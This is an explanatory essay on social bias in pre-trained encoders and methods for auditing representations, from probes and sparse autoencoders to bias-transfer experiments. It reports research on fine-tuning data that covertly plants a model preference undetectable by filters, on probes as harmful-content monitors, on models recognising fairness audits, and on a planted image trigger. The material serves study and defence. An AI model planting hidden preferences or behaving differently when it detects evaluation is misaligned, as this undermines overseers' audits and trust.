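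In contrastive training on images, the encoder learns to match two cropped views of the same photograph. A feature lowers the loss if it appears in both views and differs between photographs, as hair, clothing and a hospital corridor do. Matching pictures with captions works similarly. Each batch of CLIP's training has 32,768 candidates, so guessing gives a loss of log 32,768, or 10.4. If a picture and its caption both show that the subject is a woman, and half of the other captions describe men, the encoders can rule out half of the candidates and lower the loss by 0.69, provided no other feature has already ruled them out.

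The training task influences which attributes the features retain. SimCLRv2's training randomly distorts colours, which makes colour a poor clue for matching. Steed and Caliskan found a strong skin-tone association in iGPT (d = 1.26) and none in SimCLRv2 (−0.19), which fits this explanation, though the two encoders differ in other ways. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* reports that vision transformers have similar numbers of biases in their early layers whatever the training objective. In later layers, models trained to discriminate between images had fewer biases than models trained to generate images.

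### Which features take up the most room

Two features can be equally useful to a model and still occupy very different shares of its representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave small networks strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each network was trained to output an easy feature, the value of one chosen digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

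The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the representation each feature explained. If φ is the representation, with its average subtracted, and φ̂ is the best linear prediction of φ from the feature's value, then

R² = average of [ 1 − ‖φ̂ − φ‖² / ‖φ‖² ]

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that an easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and a hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

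Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap between the two narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Another part is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads it over more dimensions. Features that are more common in the training data also tend to take up a larger share of the representation. These tendencies held across several types of network, although some combinations of task and architecture weakened or even reversed them.

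Networks trained on images also tend to learn easy patterns early. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) used pictures of digits in which each digit usually had its own background colour. Networks tended to pick up the colour in the first rounds of training, and relied on it more when it matched the digit more consistently.

If these results carry over to web-scale encoders, a person's apparent sex should account for more of the representation's variance than, for example, whether their experience suits a particular job. Sex is common in the data and easy to infer from pronouns or hair, while judging suitability requires combining many facts. Cosine similarity would respond more to sex, since high-variance features affect distances most. But a larger share of the variance doesn't make a feature more important to the model's output. The hard feature had a twentieth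 of the variance, and the networks still output it without error.

### More features than dimensions

So far a direction has meant a difference between two word vectors. Contextual models have similar directions, partly because of how they produce their predictions. The last layer takes the dot product of the representation with a vector for each candidate word, then converts the results into probabilities so that the difference between two words' dot products is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. For the model to give "she" four times the probability of "he", the representation must again have a dot product of log 4 with the difference between the two word vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of this process and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the statistics of the training data.

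An encoder whose representations have 768 numbers can have at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, but a web corpus contains far more than 768 useful features. The popular explanation for how an encoder can represent more features than it has dimensions is superposition, in which features get directions that are only nearly at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so there is room for many thousands of them with little overlap.

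This works as long as few features are present at once. If 20 features of strength 1 are active along random directions in 768 dimensions, measuring one of them gives its true value plus an error of about √(20/768), or 0.16. With several hundred active, the error would be almost as large as the signal. The overlap also makes it hard to remove one feature without affecting others, because deleting its direction slightly changes every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

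A model probably learns a direction for toxicity in the same way as it learns one for gender. Insults, slurs and threats are more likely to follow hostile text, whatever the topic, so one component that raises the probability of all of them lowers the loss on abusive pages about both football and immigration. If the abusive pages in a corpus mention a minority more often than other pages do, the toxicity direction will probably overlap with the direction for that minority, and a system that uses the toxicity direction to measure toxicity will score harmless mentions of the group too high. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes features linked to unintended behaviour as generally weak and entangled with the features that developers want.

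### Tracing bias back to pre-training

After pre-training a language model, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, so biased behaviour could come from either stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two by swapping the instruction data. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction sets and on each other's, three times per combination with different random seeds. They scored every fine-tuned model on 32 cognitive biases. Most are errors of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality", though the list includes stereotyping.

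Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfect grouping, sorting the models by pre-trained model scored 0.104 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even the better grouping is loose. But the result also held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

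OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in corpus, and any of these differences could explain the grouping. The fine-tuning method also updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have helped preserve the original models' behavior, although the Llama and Mistral versions did not have this limitation. Itzhak and colleagues report scores before fine-tuning for three biases, and both models started close to zero on all three. The score for one of them, a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions, went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. If these biases came from pre-training, it created only a disposition toward them, which appeared after fine-tuning.

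Wang and colleagues worked in the other direction, from data to behaviour. They used fine-tuning datasets that make a model favour some target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect the targets. The researchers ran the data through a model that had not yet trained on it, averaged the internal vectors at the end of each example, and added a multiple of this average to the model's vectors while it answered questions like "What is your favourite animal?" They then fine-tuned the model to see whether the prediction was right. For Qwen3-14B, the target appeared in this percentage of answers:

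| Target | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the first two fairly well, badly underestimated Reagan, and got the direction wrong for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut New York's share, to 0.8%, so that drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The researchers report the best result from a range of multipliers, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be for someone who didn't know the answer.

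Wang and colleagues changed the model's vectors and saw its answers change, which is causal evidence that the averages contain a signal about the target. A pre-trained encoder can evidently represent regularities in text that human readers and keyword filters miss. The experiment doesn't establish that training uses the signal in the same way, and the result for Reagan suggests that training does much more. It also concerns fine-tuning on datasets made up entirely of loaded examples, whereas web corpora are mixtures in which such a signal would be much more dilute.

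Neither experiment varied the pre-training corpus. The direct test would pre-train the same architecture twice, on corpora that differ only in the suspect material. Itzhak and colleagues rejected a version of this as too expensive. Word vectors take much less compute to retrain, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) had already presented a method for tracing their biases to sources in the training data.

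## How can a representation be audited?

Without retraining an encoder, an auditor can still collect its vectors and test what a classifier can predict from them.

### Running a probe

Suppose the employer wants to know whether its résumé encoder reveals applicants' sex. An audit would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the attribute and the population. Sex may be easy to predict across all applicants because nurses and software engineers write different résumés, so an employer worried about one vacancy should test applicants for that vacancy.
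2. Obtain a label for each person, ideally from the applicants themselves.
3. Run the résumés through the encoder and save the vectors that the downstream classifier receives.
4. Train a linear probe, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, and a nonlinear one, usually a small neural network.
5. Score both probes on held-out résumés, and compare the results with the majority-class baseline (always guessing the more common sex) and with a control task.
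6. Repeat the test on shifted data, such as résumés from another country.

A large enough probe can learn almost any labelling by itself, so an audit needs a control task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied part-of-speech tags in ELMo, an older encoder whose vectors depend on context. For the control, each word in the vocabulary is given one random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

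A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

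In a résumé audit, the control has to assign random labels to something that recurs across applicants, such as their most recent employer. If each applicant got a separate random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen applicants, and the control would look reassuring however powerful the probe was. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea in one of its controls. Its probes predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will succeed, which depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control gives all states at the same position the same random label.

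Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task only memorises, so the task may be fairly trivial and nothing like real language.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented. The auditor trains on 8,000 résumés and tests on 2,000 others, of which 54% are from men.

| | Accuracy on the test résumés |
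|---|---|
| Always guessing "man" | 54% |
| Linear probe, applicants' real sex | 88% |
| Linear probe, random label for each employer | 57% |

The gap between 88% and 54% accuracy shows that a simple classifier can predict the recorded sex of applicants like these from their vectors. With 2,000 résumés, the sampling error is only about 1.4 points either way.

The gap between 88% and 57% makes it unlikely that the probe works by memorising which employers' staff are mostly men, since it could memorise almost nothing about employers. The probe may still rely on features correlated with sex, such as ballet. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour learning the concept alone.

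A nonlinear probe might score 91%, with 79% on the control, but its three-point gain over the linear probe could easily come from its capacity to memorise. If the linear probe had scored 55%, the auditor could conclude only that this kind of probe, with this much data, had failed. If the linear probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 70% on French résumés, its rule would depend partly on local cues, though a probe retrained on them might still reach 88%.

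### Counting bits instead of mistakes

Two probes can have the same accuracy even though one needed a much more complicated rule, or far more examples, to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probability p(yᵢ | zᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ for vector zᵢ, the labels cost

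−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | zᵢ) bits.

Alice needs almost no bits to send Bob a label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly, but she needs many bits when the probe is confidently wrong. Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so Alice must send that too. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

Sending 10,000 labels for two sexes takes 10,000 bits without a probe. With a probe that is right 88% of the time and gives its answers 88% probability, the labels take about 5,300 bits. If the probe is a simple rule that takes 500 bits to send, the total is 5,800. An equally accurate probe that takes 4,500 bits to send brings the total to 9,800, only 200 fewer than with no probe.

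In practice, an auditor can avoid calculating how many bits it takes to describe the probe by using what Voita and Titov call the online code, which only requires retraining an ordinary probe on growing subsets of the data. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a model. She and the receiver each train a probe on that block, use it to encode and decode the next, larger block, then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total message is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

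Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a neural network scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. Those scores look fairly close, but the description lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, the network scored higher on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real tags still had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302.

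### From presence to use

Even a short description length shows only that an attribute is easy to extract from a representation, not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probes did about equally well whether or not the model's task needed the attribute.

*Amnesic Probing* tests whether a model uses an attribute by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions change. The researchers trained a linear probe on vectors from BERT, deleted the direction it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the majority class. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against a 59% baseline, but deleting this information left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Across the six properties tested,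 probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

Deleting anything from a vector can damage it, so the method has two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retrains its last stage, to test whether losing that property alone accounts for the damage.

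Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with INLP, the original deletion method, and two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, found from the class averages. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the vectors as little as possible. Each cell shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy first with the property deleted, and then with random directions deleted instead. The unaltered model scored 94%.

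| Method | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 9% / 5% | 15% / 5% | 73% / 90% |
| Mean projection | 79% / 94% | 65% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| LEACE | 87% / 94% | 71% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. For grammatical role, INLP applied 779 projections to vectors of only 768 numbers. The other methods passed the random-deletion control, and their results suggest that the original experiment greatly overstated how much BERT depends on grammatical role.

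For the employer, the equivalent test is to remove sex from each applicant's vector, rerun the existing scoring model, and compare the change in ranking with the change from removing a random direction. With two sexes, mean projection deletes only one direction, so little other information should be lost. But that direction probably also carries some information about other things, such as nursing experience. A changed ranking would show that the scores depend on the direction, and the auditor would still have to work out how much of the change was due to sex.

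### Sparse autoencoders

Amnesic probing requires the auditor to name the attribute in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that learns a dictionary of tens of thousands of directions, or features, and rebuilds each of the model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers examine the texts that activate a direction, label it (for example, "female names"), then set its weight to zero and see how the model's output changes.

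In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked the language model Gemma-2-9B to match 41 occupations with races, sexes and levels of education. They measured racial and gender bias as the distance from an even spread, and educational bias as the distance from American labour statistics. In each layer, they switched off the 100 features that ranked highest either by estimated effect on the output or by correlation with the demographic labels.

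Switching off one set of features, selected by their estimated effects, cut racial bias by 34% and lowered the model's accuracy at telling race from names by only 2%. Switching off only the features selected by both estimated effect and correlation could raise racial bias by more than 95%. For education, switching off features selected by effect increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began answering "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything, while switching off those selected by correlation reduced it by about 31%. So an auditor can't tell from a feature's name, or from how it was found, whether removing it will help.

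Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that ordinary text shows how features vary together, whereas an intervention changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, often producing a vector that no ordinary text would. In four combinations of model and sparse autoencoder, predictions based on linear probes got the direction of a single feature's effect right 17–35% of the time, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. The probe-based predictions did worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last word predicts no effect for a feature that is active elsewhere.

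The dictionaries that SAEs learn may also be less meaningful than they look. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some components frozen at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of precise editing (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. If real models are similar, an SAE would be most likely to miss attributes that are rare in the corpus, such as membership of a small minority.

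A supervised probe followed by a controlled removal works better when the auditor can name the attribute, while sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding attributes nobody thought to test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that even a clean intervention supports only a claim about what the edit does, and that explaining the unedited model takes further evidence.

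### Probes for harmful content

Developers also use probes to detect harmful requests and answers from a language model's internal vectors. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer, kept the vector entries that the probes weighted most heavily, and fed them to a small classifier called SIREN. Using a 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN had an average F1 score of 86.7 on seven benchmarks. Qwen3Guard, a safety model built from the same model, scored 83.4. SIREN probably benefited from training on those benchmarks' training data, whereas the safety models were tested as released. But it also did better on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it hadn't trained on.

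In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes and a text-reading monitor more fairly by training both on the same source of data. The text monitor had an AUROC of 0.995, an off-the-shelf safety model had 0.996, and four kinds of probe had between 0.965 and 0.982. The probes' alarm thresholds were also less reliable. The probe with the highest AUROC was set to raise false alarms on 5% of safe responses but raised them on 19% in the test, compared with about 6% for the text monitors. Probes need much less compute to run because they use vectors the model has already computed. One probe caught 91% of harmful responses while they were still being written, with few false alarms.

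These probes classify the text that the model is currently processing, so their success doesn't show that the model has memorised any harmful document. Jiao and colleagues speculate that the features come from harmful material in the pre-training data.

### When a clean score is wrong

An encoder can get a perfect score on one measure of bias and still be biased by another. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted the gender direction. Gender-neutral words no longer had any bias by the original measure, which was a word's position along that direction. Gonen and Goldberg then had an algorithm sort the 500 words that had been most male-biased and the 500 that had been most female-biased into two clusters, without labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before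 the deletion. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

Deleting the gender direction moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it near "receptionist" and "caregiver", which move in the same way. Career and family words also kept their association with men's and women's names on the WEAT. Some words remain close because they share a topic. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", for example, which would be close together in any sensible embedding. Whatever the reason for their closeness, a hiring model that learns to mark down one stereotypically female word can extend the penalty to its neighbours without using the gender direction.

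The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. Ramos and colleagues tested 29 versions of CLIP on photographs of people. They measured bias by how evenly each model found the right caption for different groups, first on all the photographs and then on five clusters of similar ones. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photographs containing guitars.

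For gender, the rank correlation between overall bias and bias within a cluster was 0.59 for watermarked photographs, 0.29 for music, 0.16 for walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. Only the first was statistically significant. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 photographs, so part of the disagreement is probably noise. It is still a problem when choosing an encoder by its overall score, because the photographs in the application may resemble one cluster much more than they resemble the whole test set.

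The results of auditing a model's decisions can also depend on how the audit is designed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that in simulated hiring by language models, design choices such as the order of candidates had effects comparable in size to those of demographics. Two of the models tested, Sonnet 5 and Terra, always identified the audit as a fairness test when it was presented openly. When they were shown one candidate at a time, Sonnet 5 did so only 10% of the time and Terra 44%.

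### Getting the labels

Nearly all of these tests require data on each person's sex, race or other attribute, which most organisations don't have. A common substitute is to guess from names. When Shan and Mueller had Gemma-2-9B do this, it was right 87% of the time for gender and 95% for race in the easier of two formats. Its mistakes were uneven across names. It tended to guess "female" for names it couldn't clearly classify by gender, such as Chiharu and Jiao, and it sometimes assigned less common Asian names to other races.

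Random label errors make an encoder look more private and a system look fairer. If 13% of the labels are wrong at random, a probe that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 83% of the time, and a 20-point gap between two groups of equal size appears to be about 15 points. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If the labels come from names and the names are still in the résumés, the probe can learn to copy the labeller's mistakes, and its accuracy will look too high.

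In the European Union, the law also restricts which labels an auditor may collect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so an employer needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them. The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

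The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, widened the exception. It now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had wanted to permit such processing whenever it was "necessary", but legislators kept the stricter test of "strictly necessary", which the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January. Both versions of the exception include safeguards. The 2024 version applied only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice, and it required the holder to delete the sensitive data once the bias was corrected.

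The employer can therefore use ethnicity labels to audit its résumé encoder if it can show that nothing less intrusive would work. The Act's data-governance duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to it, because the same law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Because the exception names providers and deployers, an independent researcher would probably have to work on behalf of one of them or rely on another ground, such as the applicants' explicit consent. The rules may change again, as a separate proposal would amend the GDPR. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

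## Do biased representations lead to biased decisions?

An audit may show an employer that its résumé encoder associates nursing with women, or that a probe can predict an applicant's sex from the vector for her résumé. The employer also needs to know whether a less biased encoder would change who gets shortlisted. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on later tasks.

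Researchers distinguish intrinsic bias, which they measure in the pre-trained model, from downstream bias, which they measure in the behaviour of a system built on it. In some experiments, they change the intrinsic bias of one model, rebuild the system and check whether its decisions change. In others, they compare many models, or many occupations within one model, to see whether intrinsic and downstream bias are correlated. Such a correlation can't show that pre-training caused the downstream bias, because the task data often contain the same stereotypes as the pre-training corpus.

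### What a fair representation guarantees

Some theory supports the hypothesis. Ramos and colleagues cite other researchers' proofs that fairer representations lead to fairer outcomes downstream.

Suppose a classifier C shortlists 45% of men and 30% of women. Someone who sees only its decisions could guess "man" for everyone on the shortlist and "woman" for everyone else. This guess would be right for 45% of the men and 70% of the women, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 57.5%. In general, if the shortlisting rates differ by g, this guess has a balanced accuracy of (1 + g)/2. C computes its decisions from the representation z, so anyone with z and C can make the same guess.

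Now suppose that no predictor of any kind can tell sex from z with a balanced accuracy above (1 + ε)/2. Then g can't exceed ε, because otherwise C itself would provide a better predictor. Every classifier that uses only z must therefore satisfy

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)| ≤ ε

If the best possible predictor of sex has a balanced accuracy of 52%, the shortlisting rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. If its balanced accuracy is 88%, the limit is 76 points, which still allows a large difference.

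The guarantee holds only if C receives nothing but z, the encoder has not been fine-tuned or otherwise changed since the audit, and the applicants resemble the people in the audit. ε must also hold for every possible predictor, but an auditor tries only a few probes and may miss a better one.

The guarantee also covers only demographic parity. Even if z reveals nothing about sex, a classifier can behave like System 2 in the earlier example, which shortlisted men and women at equal rates but missed a larger share of the qualified women. Limiting the gap in true-positive rates requires that sex be unpredictable from z among qualified applicants.

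The theorem guarantees that decisions based on a fair representation are fair. Decisions based on an unfair representation can still be fair, because C may not use the information about sex in z. The theorem also doesn't cover association tests such as WEAT, which measure distances between words rather than how well sex can be predicted from z. It is therefore consistent with an experiment that finds no link between WEAT scores and decisions.

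### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a language encoder similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it for two tasks: recognising people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" or "he", and how negative its predicted descriptions of various groups were.

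The researchers then applied SentDebias, an algorithm that finds a bias direction and subtracts it from the word vectors. This reduced the association between pronouns and occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier behaved much as before. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography had originally used "he". Even when they subtracted 50 times the usual amount, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the pattern in the untreated model.

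A network trained only on the biographies task, without pre-training, learned much the same bias as the pre-trained model. Its accuracy was lower (80.4% rather than 86.3%), but its pattern of bias correlated at 0.93 with the pre-trained model's. Biased task data are therefore enough to produce a biased classifier, though pre-training may still have an effect when the task data are fair.

For toxic comments, the correlation was lower, at 0.64. The median bias fell somewhat without pre-training, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not. The classifier without pre-training was also much less accurate (67.4%, compared with 94.3%), which makes the two classifiers hard to compare.

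Steed and colleagues also used regression to separate the effects of task data and intrinsic bias. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's true-positive rate relative to men's. Reducing intrinsic bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, a one-standard-deviation rise in negative associations with a group went with 3.7% more false alarms, while a 10% rise in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic went with 6.3% more.

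SentDebias has a weak effect, possibly because it removes too little of the bias. Gonen and Goldberg found that stereotypically female words stay close together after the gender direction is removed. Fine-tuning could rebuild a bias from what is left.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with a different repair. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech in one dataset, while penalising it for relying on words that name groups, such as "Muslim" and "black". They then discarded the classifier, kept the encoder, and fine-tuned it on a second hate-speech dataset without the penalty. They measured false alarms on 25,000 harmless sentences from the New York Times that mention such groups.

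When the first dataset came from the social network Gab and the second from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the final classifier passed 81.2% of the harmless sentences. A classifier fine-tuned only on Stormfront passed 73.1%. One first trained on Gab without the penalty passed 77.0%, so roughly half of the improvement came from the extra training. With the datasets swapped, the final classifier passed 75.3%, compared with 72.1% and 66.7% for the other two, but the results varied so much between runs that these differences could be due to chance.

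The evidence was more consistent on 77,000 sentences that earlier researchers had generated from templates. Jin and colleagues added up how far each group's false-alarm rate was from the overall rate. On Stormfront the total was 11.5 without earlier training, 8.3 with ordinary training on Gab and 6.9 with the repair. On Gab the totals were 20.0, 14.0 and 12.2. Applying the penalty directly during the final stage worked much better, with totals of 3.8 on Stormfront and 4.2 on Gab.

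The repair was less successful when the new task differed more from the original one. Jin and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise occupations without revealing gender, then fine-tuned it for coreference resolution (working out which person a pronoun refers to). The performance gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that went against them was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 without the repair. But the gap was smaller still, at 8.0 points, for a model that had not been trained on the occupation task.

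These experiments don't really contradict Steed and colleagues, who regard the two sets of results as compatible. SentDebias removes a general direction from word vectors, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the encoder not to use group names for a particular task and then, in the hate-speech tests, used that encoder for nearly the same task. Jin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was less likely to restore the importance of group names after the repair.

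It is also possible to add bias and see whether it carries over. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued RoBERTa's pre-training on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after filtering out hateful material. Left-leaning Reddit text moved the model's answers to a political questionnaire from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most of the other shifts were small. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the same hate-speech data, and scored it separately for each group that the hate speech targeted:

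| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hatred of dominant groups. The scores for detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people fit this conclusion well, but the right-leaning Reddit model was the worst of the four at detecting hatred of men. Most of the differences are one or two points, and the researchers give no margin of error for individual groups.

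They found a similar effect in misinformation detection. Left-leaning models were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with left-wing ones, and right-leaning models did the reverse. Everything after pre-training was the same, so the added text must have caused any real differences, though its topics or quality may have contributed as well as its politics. Adding right-leaning Reddit text also lowered overall balanced accuracy on this task from 88.8% to 86.0%.

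Bias from pre-training can remain after a lot of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one hate-speech dataset with nearly 77,000 training examples did not erase the differences.

### Changing the task data

If the task data explain most of the downstream bias, balancing them should reduce it. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers using "she" and "he", but the pattern of bias barely changed (correlation 0.94). They suggest that equal numbers don't alter the contexts in which words appear. Women's and men's biographies could still differ in ways that affect how easy they are to classify.

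With toxic comments, they went further and removed every comment that mentioned a listed group. A network without pre-training then lost its original pattern of bias (correlation 0.09), but pre-trained RoBERTa kept its own (0.93). RoBERTa even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. This is the best evidence *for* bias transfer in their paper, because the task data no longer mentioned these groups, so the prejudice had to come largely from pre-training. The pre-trained model did improve somewhat, which the correlation doesn't show. Its false-alarm rate fell by 7.2% for each 10% cut in mentions.

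When balancing the data fails to remove bias, pre-training isn't always the cause. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) examines undesirable links between individual words and labels. The researchers reweighted the training examples to weaken these links, then fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa. On two datasets, strong evidence of bias remained. But networks trained only on the reweighted data also had strong biases, so the reweighting must have left some bias in the data. On a third dataset, only the networks without pre-training were clearly biased.

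Balancing worked much better in an experiment with photographs. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) built a biased model by training it to classify faces as men's or women's. They then fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to recognise each of 11 attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. For four attributes, the resulting classifier was more biased than any of three classifiers built on less gendered models. For the other seven, starting from the gendered model did not make the classifier more biased.

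The risk was greater when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning images, and when it was harder to see than gender. With more fine-tuning images, the gendered model's extra bias disappeared, at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky then tested ordinary pre-trained encoders on images in which women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. MoCo, an encoder trained without labels, was the most accurate and the most biased. Its classifier wrongly saw bags under men's eyes far more often than under women's. Adding more women with bags under their eyes to the fine-tuning images, while keeping the total at 1,024, had a large effect:

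| Women's share of the fine-tuning images with the attribute | AUROC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

Reweighting the existing images as if women's share were 40% took fewer resources but was less effective, leaving a gap of 17 points. Women's share of the test images stayed at 20% in both cases. A developer would therefore have to make the training data more balanced than the population on which the system will run.

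### When balanced data aren't enough

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, got less reassuring results. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and pre-trained a network on the altered dataset. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images contained no squares. Adding a square to a test image made the adapted network more likely to misclassify it, whether they had trained only the last layer or the whole network. The effect was weaker when they trained the whole network, and several other network designs were then mostly unaffected.

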